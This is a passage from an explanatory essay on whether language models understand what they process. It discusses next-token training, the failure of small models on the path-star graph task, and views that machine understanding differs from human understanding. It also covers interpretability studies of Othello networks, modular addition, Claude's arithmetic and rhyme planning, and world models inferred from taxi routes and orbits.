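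Small improvements on common words reduce a model's loss more than solving the crime does. If "said" occurs 1,000 times and a model raises its probability from 50% to 51% each time, its total loss falls by about 29 bits, nine times the reduction from solving the crime. A model can also guess the culprit without following the clues. It might learn that in such books the culprit is usually one of the two least suspicious characters. If it gives each of them 50%, its loss on the culprit's name is only 1 bit whenever the rule holds, so it gets most of the possible reduction.

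Training therefore does reward understanding, but only weakly, at least at this one word. The same abilities also help with other words, because a model that keeps track of who knows what can better predict a liar's alibi or a nervous reply, in this book and in millions of others. As the model makes the easy improvements, the harder ones also become a larger share of the remaining gain. Reinforcement learning can reward understanding much more strongly. If the task is to name the culprit and a checker scores only the name, the whole reward depends on a word that hardly affected the loss in pretraining.

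### Predictors and imitators

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that a model trained on text written mostly by people isn't necessarily limited to their abilities, because predicting text can be harder than writing it. He supposes that the internet contains a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. The person who wrote it could pick 83 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,051. A model that reads from left to right is given 8,051 first and has to factor it to predict the primes, which is harder. If the primes have hundreds of digits, no published method for ordinary computers is fast enough to factor their product.

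Yudkowsky also gives more ordinary examples of how predicting text can be harder than writing it. A predictor has to anticipate experimental results that scientists only had to observe and report. It also has to know people well enough to tell which mistakes they will make. He compares such a predictor to an actress who can play an error-prone character without being error-prone herself. An author may have spent hours on a passage that the model must predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is "harder than being an actual human", and that it would be surprising if models that learned it ended up thinking as humans do. If so, predicting text well might require understanding, but not necessarily the human kind.

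One reply to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objects that this comparison of difficulty makes no sense, because brains also predict their sensory inputs, and doing that perfectly would be about as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. On this view, people and models differ in the data they predict, how they are built and the limits they work under. Yudkowsky answered that he meant only to rebut the idea that AIs trained to imitate human text cannot become smarter than the text.

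That narrower point is sound, because the loss keeps falling after a model reaches human ability. But as other readers pointed out, we can't infer much about what a real network will learn from what an ideal predictor would need. In the list of primes, for example, the product determines the two factors, so their entropy is zero once the product is known. Yet when the primes are very large, a real model's loss on them is still almost as high as if it were guessing.

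### The training task and the trained system

A model may learn to translate or solve mathematical problems as a by-product of learning to predict text, and researchers cannot reliably list all such by-products before they train it. Critics of language models sometimes commit the redescription fallacy by concluding that a system cannot reason because it was trained to predict tokens. Millière and Buckner trace this fallacy to forgetting about post-training and to treating the training objective as a complete description of what the system does.

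Scott Alexander makes a similar point in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* by comparing AIs to brains. Evolution shaped people for survival and reproduction, but someone working on a mathematics problem isn't thinking about reproducing. According to a theory called predictive coding, the brain learns during a person's lifetime by constantly predicting its next sensations and adjusting its connections to predict them better. A child might learn addition partly because only addition correctly predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but the child is still adding. Alexander compares AI companies to evolution and next-token prediction to predictive coding. Both kinds of learning can produce ordinary knowledge about numbers or tigers.

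This argument is a good answer to the claim that a model is *just* a next-token predictor, but it is weaker as evidence that models understand. Predictive coding is only one theory of how brains learn. Also, a brain predicts sensations that partly result from its own movements, while a base model predicts text written by others. Alexander allows that differences in what each system predicts might matter.

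Defenders who infer a trained model's abilities from its objective make the same mistake as critics who infer its limits that way, which is the redescription fallacy. Predicting a detective novel perfectly may require understanding the plot, but a network trained on detective novels may still be far from predicting them perfectly.

### A search that next-token training fails to find

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, showed that training can miss a simple solution even when that solution would lower the loss. Their task uses a "path-star" graph, in which several separate paths lead out from a central point. The model gets a shuffled list of links, a start and a goal, and has to write out the path between them. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives a small example with three paths:

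Links: 5→10, 2→7, 4→9, 1→3, 8→2, 4→5, 10→6, 4→8, 9→1

Start: 4. Goal: 7.

Links lead from 4 to 8, 5 and 9, so the first step is hard to choose. Working backwards is easy because only 2 leads to 7, only 8 leads to 2, and 4 leads to 8. The answer is 4, 8, 2, 7.

During next-token training, the model's input includes the correct answer up to the token it has to predict. When it has to predict the 2, its input already contains the 8, so it can look up the one link that starts at 8. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a show horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The cheat works for every step except the first, where the model has to choose between 8, 5 and 9. Only this step can still teach the model to search backwards, and it doesn't reward a search that is partly right. If the search had four stages with ten possible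 operations at each, training would have to find the one combination in 10,000 that works.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on up to 200,000 random graphs until they reproduced the training answers perfectly, then tested them on new graphs of the same shape. On graphs with d paths, the models chose the right path about one time in d, no better than chance. This was true of a small transformer, a larger pretrained GPT-2 model and Mamba, a network with a different design. When given a random first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. The task became easy when the models learned to write the path from the goal back to the start. On some of the easier graphs, they also succeeded if the researchers hid the earlier part of the answer during training, so that they couldn't use the cheat.

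A sufficiently powerful next-token predictor can represent any distribution over texts, including one that always gives the right path, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given those before it (the chain rule of probability). So the failure does not come from a limit on what next-token predictors can express. It also does not come from small errors that accumulate over a long answer, since the models go wrong at the first step.

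The failure is in the learning, which is a problem for Sutskever's argument. In the example above, a model that guesses the first step and then uses the cheat has a loss of log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits on that step and almost none afterwards. Unlike the culprit's name in a novel, that step accounts for nearly all the remaining loss. Training still does not find the search that would remove this loss, because no series of gradual improvements leads to it.

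Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected that the same thing happens with stories, though they did not test this on real ones. A novelist may need to settle on a backstory before writing the conflict that opens the book. A model in training sees the conflict and the backstory before it has to predict the resolution, so it may never learn to plan the three together. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) later tested models on simplified creative tasks, such as discovering new connections in an abstract network of facts. Next-token training again led to short-sighted models that memorised too much, while methods that predict several tokens at once gave more varied and original results.

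### What later experiments found

Frydenlund reproduced the failure but also found versions of the task that small transformers always learned. In one, the links of each path stayed together and in order, and the question came before the graph. This is much easier, because a model can find the first step by counting back a fixed number of places from the goal. Five months later, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) reported a stronger result, that next-token training can work on small graphs even when the links are shuffled. It was enough to mask parts of the answer during training, mix paths of different lengths, or replace the goal in the question with a point partway along the path. Each change gives the model easier pieces of the search to learn from.

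None of these methods worked well on larger graphs, but Frydenlund's results suggest that the original task is hard mainly because every example requires the whole search at once. Ordinary text contains problems of many sizes, so there is reason to doubt that the failure fully carries over to it.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, found that a model trained on next-token prediction stayed at 50% accuracy on graphs with two paths, however much data they used. When they trained it to predict one further token as well, it reached 100% with half a million examples. A simplified version of the model first attended to the goal and then traced the path backwards. On trees that branch at every step, where the cheat does not work, the model did begin to learn from next-token training alone, and it improved with more data. On a set of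 logic puzzles, accuracy rose from 10% with next-token training to 87% when the model learned to predict seven tokens ahead, but on an arithmetic game it rose only from 60% to 65%. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports close to 100% on path-star graphs with a different addition to the training objective.

Developers can use such objectives in large models too, as they did with DeepSeek-V3. A model that writes out a chain of thought can also avoid the problem by tracing the path backwards from the goal before it answers. The models in Bachmann and Nagarajan's main experiments had to give the first step immediately.

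Even ordinary next-token training leads models to represent things that don't help predict the very next token. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, studied how this happens. A transformer can draw on what it computed at earlier tokens, so during training an error in predicting the fiftieth token also changes how it processes the tenth. It also uses the same weights at every position, so what it learns for one position will appear at others. When the researchers blocked both routes in small models, these representations became much weaker.

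Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) later found a version of the path task in which next-token training succeeds. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, they replaced the many small graphs with a single large one, which the model had to memorise link by link in its weights. On graphs of up to 50,000 points, models predicted the difficult first step with as much as 100% accuracy for paths they had never seen as a whole, even when training left out the later steps of the path.

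A network can memorise such links in two ways. It can store a look-up table of which points are neighbours, or it can arrange the points in a map, with those on the same path close together. Both reproduce the links, but only the map makes it easy to find the first step towards a distant goal. The researchers found that small models tended to form the table first and the map later, even when trained on the links alone, and they can only partly explain why. In this case training produced more structure than was needed to fit the data, whereas on the small graphs it produced too little to solve the task. A low loss on the links would not have distinguished the table from the map, so the researchers had to test the models on new paths and examine how they had arranged the points.

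## The view that machines understand in a different way from people

A network that builds an internal map of its subject may build one quite unlike a person's. Some researchers therefore think that there are several kinds of understanding, and that machines may have their own.

### More than one kind of understanding

*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) criticised the assumption that understanding is a single, uniform thing that language models lack. It argued that models acquire one type, a structural understanding of language, and that there is no theoretical reason not to call this understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, asked what such a type of understanding might be like. A 2022 survey of 480 researchers in their field found them about evenly split, with 51% agreeing that a model trained only on text could in principle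 understand language in some non-trivial sense.

In Mitchell and Krakauer's account, human understanding depends on concepts, which are mental models of things, situations and oneself, connected by knowledge of what causes what. People also try to compress what they know. Ptolemy described the motion of the planets with circles upon circles, Kepler replaced these with ellipses, and Newton explained the ellipses by gravity. Mitchell and Krakauer thought that language models relied instead on huge numbers of statistical correlations, some of which were only shortcuts. BERT, an early model from Google, came close to human scores on a test of reasoning about arguments, partly by using words such as "not" in the answer options as clues. When researchers removed these clues, its score fell to chance.

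Mitchell and Krakauer asked whether a system that used correlations well enough to match or surpass people would still be taking a "shortcut", or would have "a new, nonhuman form of understanding". Their possible examples were DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays chess, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They compared ways of understanding to species adapted to different environments. Large statistical models would do best on problems that need a vast store of recorded knowledge, and people on problems with little data and clear causes.

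The weak point in this argument is the premise that models have only correlations. A model that learns from correlations in text may come to represent what produced them, and a model that runs programs and gets the results can learn about causes by acting. Keller and Eisenmann, however, repeat the worry that a system may be unable to gain causal knowledge by learning correlations. Mitchell and Krakauer were describing systems like GPT-3, and were partly guessing about what such systems contain.

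Mitchell still thinks machines differ from people in this way. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) introduces an interview in which she calls AI an "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms. She applies the same phrase to babies and animals, and wants to adapt the methods psychologists use to study them. A baby may succeed at a task for a different reason than an adult would, so a psychologist has to check why it succeeded. In *Understanding large language models demands distinguishing human projection from machine cognition*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) go further and propose what they call machine experientialism, the view that models build their own form of understanding from their training texts. They say researchers should look for the distinct logic of that understanding instead of listing human-like traits.

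The view that machines understand in a different way from people can't be tested if every success counts as evidence that a machine understands and every strange mistake as evidence that it understands *differently*. Its defenders need to say in advance where the difference will appear, as Mitchell and Krakauer did when they predicted which problems would suit machines and which would suit people. The opposite view can also be untestable. *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* (2025) treats understanding as a matter of degree and assumes that deep understanding is human-like by definition, so a non-human kind could never count as deep, whatever it allowed a machine to do.

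### Concepts, mechanisms, history and experience

The claim that machines understand "differently" could mean that they use different concepts, rely on different mechanisms, learned in a different way, or lack the experience that accompanies human understanding. Only some of these differences would make their understanding a different kind of understanding.

A system's concepts determine what it treats as alike. A chess program might group positions in a way that no player has a name for. If players could learn the grouping with practice, the program would differ from them only in degree, as a botanist differs from people who can't tell similar plants apart. A concept that no amount of teaching could give to a person would be a much better candidate for a difference in kind.

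Two systems can also reach the same answers by different mechanisms, like the look-up table and the equation for falling objects. Whether that alone is a difference in kind depends on whether understanding means having a certain inner structure or having certain abilities. If people and machines both mix rules and shortcuts, in different proportions, they again differ in degree.

The way a system learned usually causes other differences in understanding, rather than being a further difference itself. Children learn words while they see and handle things, which is the grounding that Harnad finds missing in ChatGPT. But people can learn a city's layout by walking around it or by studying a map, and may find their way equally well afterwards. A different history makes understanding different in kind only for those who count the right history as part of understanding.

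An AI that learns differently from people can still develop familiar concepts. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Yet in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) found that they could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the activity inside its network.

Conscious experience is the clearest example of how human and machine understanding might differ in kind. Mitchell and Krakauer report the argument that people know what "tickle" means because they have bodies, while a language model has never felt a tickle. More text would not give it the feeling. This matters a lot for words like "tickle" and "pain", but it is hard to see why it would matter much for "prime number". The argument also assumes that models have no experiences.

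### Understanding concepts, facts and principles

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from the idea, common in philosophy, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected. They then distinguish three tiers of understanding by what a model connects.

*Conceptual understanding* involves connecting different appearances of the same thing. The Golden Gate Bridge, for example, may appear in a model's input as the phrase "San Francisco's most famous landmark", as its name in another language or as a photograph. Researchers at Anthropic found an internal feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to all of these. When they greatly amplified it, the model generated text identifying itself as the bridge, so the feature affected its output.

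*State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts that happen to be connected in the world. Marie Curie was a physicist, for example, but she might never have become one, whereas being a mammal is part of what it is to be a cat. A model with this kind of understanding has an internal link between Curie and physics, as well as a tendency to write certain words in a certain order. This link is static, but the model may update others as things change. If a character in a story walks from the kitchen to the garden, a model that tracks the story should place her in the garden.

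*Principled understanding* connects many facts through one rule. The main evidence for it is a phenomenon called grokking, in which a network appears for a long time only to memorise its training examples, then suddenly starts to answer new ones correctly. Its internal complexity usually falls at the same time, which suggests that it has replaced the memorised examples with a simpler rule.

The tiers make "Does this model understand?" a much more specific question. A model might have a good concept of a bridge and know a few facts about bridges, but have no grasp of the principles that keep them up. Beckmann and Queloz therefore ask which mechanisms a model uses for a particular task, and how high in the hierarchy those mechanisms reach. The clearest examples of grokking come from small networks that learn a single task, so they don't show how often large models reach the top tier.

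### Many mechanisms at once

People have these tiers of understanding too, but Beckmann and Queloz think models combine them differently. When a model acquires a higher form of understanding, it keeps the lower mechanisms. Memorised passages, statistics about short sequences of words, rough heuristics and compact rules exist side by side, and several may contribute to the same answer. A person typically looks for one compact explanation instead. Mitchell and Krakauer likewise think that people have a strong innate drive towards such explanations.

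Suppose someone asks a model whether the Golden Gate Bridge was in San Francisco in 1900. Many sentences mention the bridge and the city together, which favours "yes", even though the bridge did not open until 1937. Beckmann and Queloz suggest that an internal feature for the year 1900 might suppress the usual link between bridge and city, though they knew of no test of this idea. A person who remembers the opening date can answer in one step, because a bridge that did not exist yet could not have been in San Francisco.

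Training does little to remove overlapping mechanisms from a model. A heuristic that improves some predictions lowers the loss, even if the model also has a rule that covers the same cases. Several mechanisms together can also be more accurate than one. If three independent mechanisms are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of cases. But mechanisms learned from the same text may well make the same mistakes, and then a majority helps much less. It is also hard to tell from a correct answer which mechanism produced it.

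### Human understanding is patchy too

One objection to this contrast is that it compares machines with an ideal of human understanding. Newton's theory is compact and causal, but most people don't understand most things as well as Newton understood the planets. They ride bicycles and flush toilets with only a vague idea of how these work, and they often overestimate how well they understand them.

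The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this in 2002. Gaviria and Corredor (2024) describe the procedure in *Understanding, fast and shallow*. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They used it to rate how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism and read an expert's account. They then rated their understanding again.

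The ratings fell by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49) in data from two of the studies. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average rating before the exercise would be higher than about 69% of those after it. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for mechanisms than for procedures such as cooking pasta, the plots of films, or facts such as capital cities. Later researchers found it in children, in experts and in people's opinions about the effects of government policies.

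One explanation is that people mistake one sort of understanding for another. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a speaker wants instructions, not a lecture on radio waves. Knowing how to use the speaker can feel like knowing its mechanism. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) adds that people may believe they know things they could easily look up with a search engine or an AI. So human understanding also has several modes, and people are not good at telling which one they have.

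These experiments undermine the claim that people usually have a deep causal model of what they understand. They don't show that people use many different mechanisms at once, because a person could have a single explanation with large gaps in it. Dual-process theories in psychology, which distinguish fast, associative thinking from slow thinking that follows explicit rules, provide better evidence for multiple mechanisms. In one experiment that Gaviria and Corredor cite, people remembered a pattern of dots while solving problems with a tempting wrong answer. They got 16% right when the memory task was easy and 3% when it was hard. This suggests that the quick, wrong answer was available all along, and that people needed spare attention to override it.

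A defender of Beckmann and Queloz can reply that a mixture of two kinds of thinking still has far fewer parts than the mixture in a large model, and that people at least *try* to find one explanation. Rozenblit and Keil's participants did notice the gaps in their understanding once they had to explain something. This is reasonable, but it makes the difference look more like one of degree. The comparison is also uneven, because researchers can record every number inside a language model, while much of what they know about human thinking comes from what people report. Human understanding may look more unified partly because people give tidy explanations of it.

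### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Researchers can more easily test whether people can learn a machine's unfamiliar concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero used but people did not, and tried to teach them to some of the world's best players.

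AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. At each step of a continuation, the network's internal activity is a list of numbers, z. The researchers compared a continuation that AlphaZero preferred (z⁺) with a worse one that it had considered (z⁻), and looked for a direction v that separated them:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t

The condition requires the concept to be at least as present in the preferred plan as in the worse one, at every step. For plans that *avoid* something, the researchers reversed the inequality. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in v, keeps most entries of v at zero, so that the concept contains as little irrelevant information as possible.

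The researchers first tested whether each candidate concept could help another AI. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the relevant positions, trained it on examples of the concept, and tested it on new ones. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only the concepts that they could reconstruct better from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in grandmasters' games, which removed 27.1% of the rest. Fewer than 1.8% of the candidates passed both filters.

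Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles for each concept unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved four new puzzles for each concept. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
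|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Together | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which tempted Black to push a pawn in front of the king, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Although the detour looks like a waste of time, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which works only because the pawn has moved. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the teaching and two afterwards.

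Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but they were surprised by the combination, which one grandmaster called useful but "not natural". Schut and colleagues speculate that AlphaZero puts less weight than people do on the value of the pieces, and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. If so, much of its apparent strangeness is a difference in degree, because it gives different priorities to familiar ideas.

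The evidence that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts is only suggestive. Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If the teaching had no effect and rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty and that the teaching may just have prompted the players to look for odd moves. A comparison group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would have helped to rule this out. The researchers made such a comparison for the AI student, which learned much less from random positions, but not for the grandmasters.

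The researchers searched only for concepts that correspond to a single direction in the network, and discarded those that they couldn't teach to another version of AlphaZero. They may well have missed or discarded any concepts that people cannot learn. So even if the grandmasters did learn the concepts they were taught, the study supports the claim that the best human players can learn *some* unfamiliar machine concepts, but leaves open whether they can learn all of them. The study also cannot show whether a grandmaster who finds AlphaZero's move has learned AlphaZero's concept or a more human one that leads to the same move.

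Unlike AlphaZero, language models learn from human writing, so many of their concepts probably start out closer to ours. But they also deal with far more than a board game, and many subjects have no clear test, like checkmate in chess, to show whether an unfamiliar idea is good.

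## What is found inside trained models

Language models may share many of our concepts, but we can't tell from their answers alone how those concepts fit together. The look-up table and the equation for falling objects also gave similar answers, but they produced them in different ways. Researchers who have a model's weights can record every number it computes. They have found world models in some networks, but other networks predict just as accurately using heuristics that don't form a coherent model of anything.

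### Reading a network and changing it

Each layer of a network represents a token as a list of numbers, called activations. To find out whether the activations contain some piece of information, researchers train a probe, a small separate program that predicts that information from the activations. For example, they can train a probe to predict a character's location using a model's activations on stories where they know the location, then test it on new stories. If the probe does much better than chance, the activations contain information about the location.

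A probe may find information that the model doesn't use. A powerful probe may also compute the answer from simpler information. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that probing and even some causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because standard analyses did not correct for the number of comparisons, they found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. A probe's score therefore means little until researchers compare it with the score of a similar probe on an untrained network.

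A stronger test is to change the activations. Researchers replace the list of activations x with x + αv, where v is the direction that stands for "in the garden" and α sets the size of the change, and let the model continue the text. If it now writes about flower beds instead of saucepans, the representation affects what it writes.

### A board inside a move predictor

The best-known use of both methods is a study of the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A player has to know the colours of discs all over the board to tell which moves are legal.

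Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of squares, without the board, colours or rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To test whether it had memorised games, the researchers removed all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version on the rest. Its error rate was 0.02% on games it had never seen.

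A probe could then read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's activations with an error rate of 1.7%. The same kind of probe never had an error rate below 25% on an untrained network. The researchers edited the activations so that the probe read one disc as having changed colour, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors per position without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, so memories of similar games are an unlikely explanation.

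Linear probes, which only multiply the activations by weights and add up the results, had failed on this network, with error rates above 20%. They had been trained to classify discs as black or white, as a human spectator would. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network instead recorded discs as belonging to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe was right 99.6% of the time, and adding a single direction to the activations changed the predicted moves as reliably as the earlier, more complicated edits.

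*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network updates its board and then uses it to find legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. As the game board fills up, a larger share of the empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the network's board still changed the moves late in the game, so the network apparently used both methods.

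The network's model of the board may also come from heuristics. Researchers who examined the network's internals in 2024 found many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. Their best guess was that the network used only a "bag" of such rules, though they couldn't rule out that it also used a compact algorithm. A network can build a world model out of heuristics, so evidence for one need not be evidence against the other.

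Later studies suggest that other networks learn such structure too. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the experiment with seven kinds of language model, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and reported more direct evidence that they learned the board. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that, in some positions, the network in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, represented the best moves later in the game and relied on them to choose the next one. This is hard to explain by heuristics about the current position alone.

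### Adding numbers on a circle

An even clearer example of a compact method comes from modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 7 = 3. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. The model trained on 30% of the possible sums, memorised them, and much later began to answer the others correctly.

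The network had learned to place the numbers on a circle. It represented a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. It then combined the two numbers using standard identities from trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

This adds the two angles, and the circle takes care of going past 113. On an ordinary clock, 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°. Together they make 450°, which is one full turn plus 90°, the position of 3. Finally, the network gave each possible answer c the score

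cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer. With k = 1, however, an answer off by one scores 0.998, almost as high. The network avoided this problem by using five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adding the scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2.

When the researchers removed these five frequencies from the network's calculations, its answers became much worse, but removing the others did not have this effect. They also found that the method had been forming gradually while the network still failed on new sums, so the sudden improvement in its score was misleading.

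This is one of the clearest examples of the top tier in Beckmann and Queloz's scheme, where one rule covers many facts. But the network only did addition, and the task alone did not determine its method. Zhong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks with a slightly different design learned a different procedure for the same sums.

### How Claude adds and plans rhymes

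In March 2025, Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then in public use. Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to imitate parts of the model. This network was easier to interpret because each of its units tended to stand for one recognisable thing. For each prompt, they drew a diagram of how these units influenced each other and the answer. They then tested the diagram by changing the corresponding activations in Claude itself.

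When Claude added 36 and 59, two paths worked in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer, roughly 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. The unit for "6 + 9" was also active in different texts, for example when Claude had to predict a journal's year of publication from its volume number. So Claude had not just memorised this sum, though it also did not use the method taught in schools.

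When asked how it got the answer, Claude said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. People describe addition this way, and Claude had read many such descriptions. It learned to add and to explain addition from different examples, and nothing in training ensured that its explanation would match its method. A model's account of its own method is therefore weak evidence of what it did. But when a model writes out the carrying step by step before it answers, the later steps can depend on the written ones.

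The researchers also gave Claude the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Units for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before Claude began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" unit, the line ended in "habit" instead. When they activated a unit for "green", Claude wrote a line that led up to "green", though it no longer rhymed. Claude had chosen a final word in advance and written a line to reach it, the sort of planning that Bachmann and Nagarajan's small models failed to learn.

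These examples may be clearer than most of what goes on in the model. Anthropic's researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Accurate directions from an incoherent map

Good predictions can also come from a bad world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. Nearly all the turns the models proposed were legal, and the models usually found a valid route to the destination.

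The researchers tested whether the models had learned the street map. A model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after any two routes that end at the same junction, because the same turns are possible from there. It should also distinguish between routes that end at different junctions. The models often failed these tests. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by one model's directions, it contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have to pass over other streets.

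The mistakes mattered once a model was forced off its chosen route. When the researchers replaced 1% of a model's turns with random legal ones, its success rate fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds. A model trained on random walks through the city handled these detours much better than one trained on the shortest routes, probably because its training data included more ways of arriving at each junction.

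The same tests on Othello networks gave a similar result. A network trained on random games had a largely coherent model of the board, while one trained on championship games did not. The two networks had the same design and training objective, so a coherent world model seems to depend partly on how varied the training data are. Li and colleagues also found the clearest board in the network trained on random games.

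In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues asked the same question about physics. They trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did very accurately. According to Newton, the orbits result from a force between each pair of bodies,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had represented this law, a little further training should have been enough for it to predict the forces. Its predictions were poor, however, and the formulas that best fitted them looked nothing like Newton's. Different samples of solar systems even gave different formulas.

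The network hardly needed to learn about forces, because one can predict a planet's next positions by continuing the ellipse through its past ones, as Kepler did. *From Observation to Insight* (2026), a paper from Oxford, argues that this problem is general. It says that machine learning is organised around prediction, whereas scientific understanding requires reusable mechanisms that explain the observations, so AI systems need designs that favour such mechanisms.

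Vafa's studies are good evidence that accurate predictions don't guarantee a coherent world model. It is harder to say how far the studies apply to large language models. A network trained only on orbits can learn about gravity only from those orbits, while a language model can also learn from physics textbooks and from solving problems about forces.

### The same picture, drawn by different networks

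*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley, 2025) compares networks with practically identical outputs. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones to vary further. A small network draws each picture by computing the colour of each point from its coordinates. One picture was a skull. The researchers trained a second network in the ordinary way, by gradually reducing its errors, until it drew the same skull.

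Kumar and colleagues then changed the weights one at a time. In the Picbreeder network, changing one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth, and changing another made an eye wink. In the second network, most changes distorted several parts of the picture at once. They call the second network's representation "fractured", because a single regularity such as left-right symmetry is split into unconnected pieces, and "entangled", because separate things, such as the mouth and the eyes, can't change independently. They suspect that large models have the same problem, and that it limits their creativity and their ability to learn new things.

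That extension to large models is still a hypothesis. It may not hold, because a language model has to deal with mouths in millions of different sentences, while a network that draws only one skull gains nothing from representing the mouth separately. Claude's "6 + 9" unit, which worked in several kinds of text, is the kind of reusable part that the second skull network lacked. But Claude's separate paths for the size and the last digit are not one unified method of addition.

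### Do different systems become alike?

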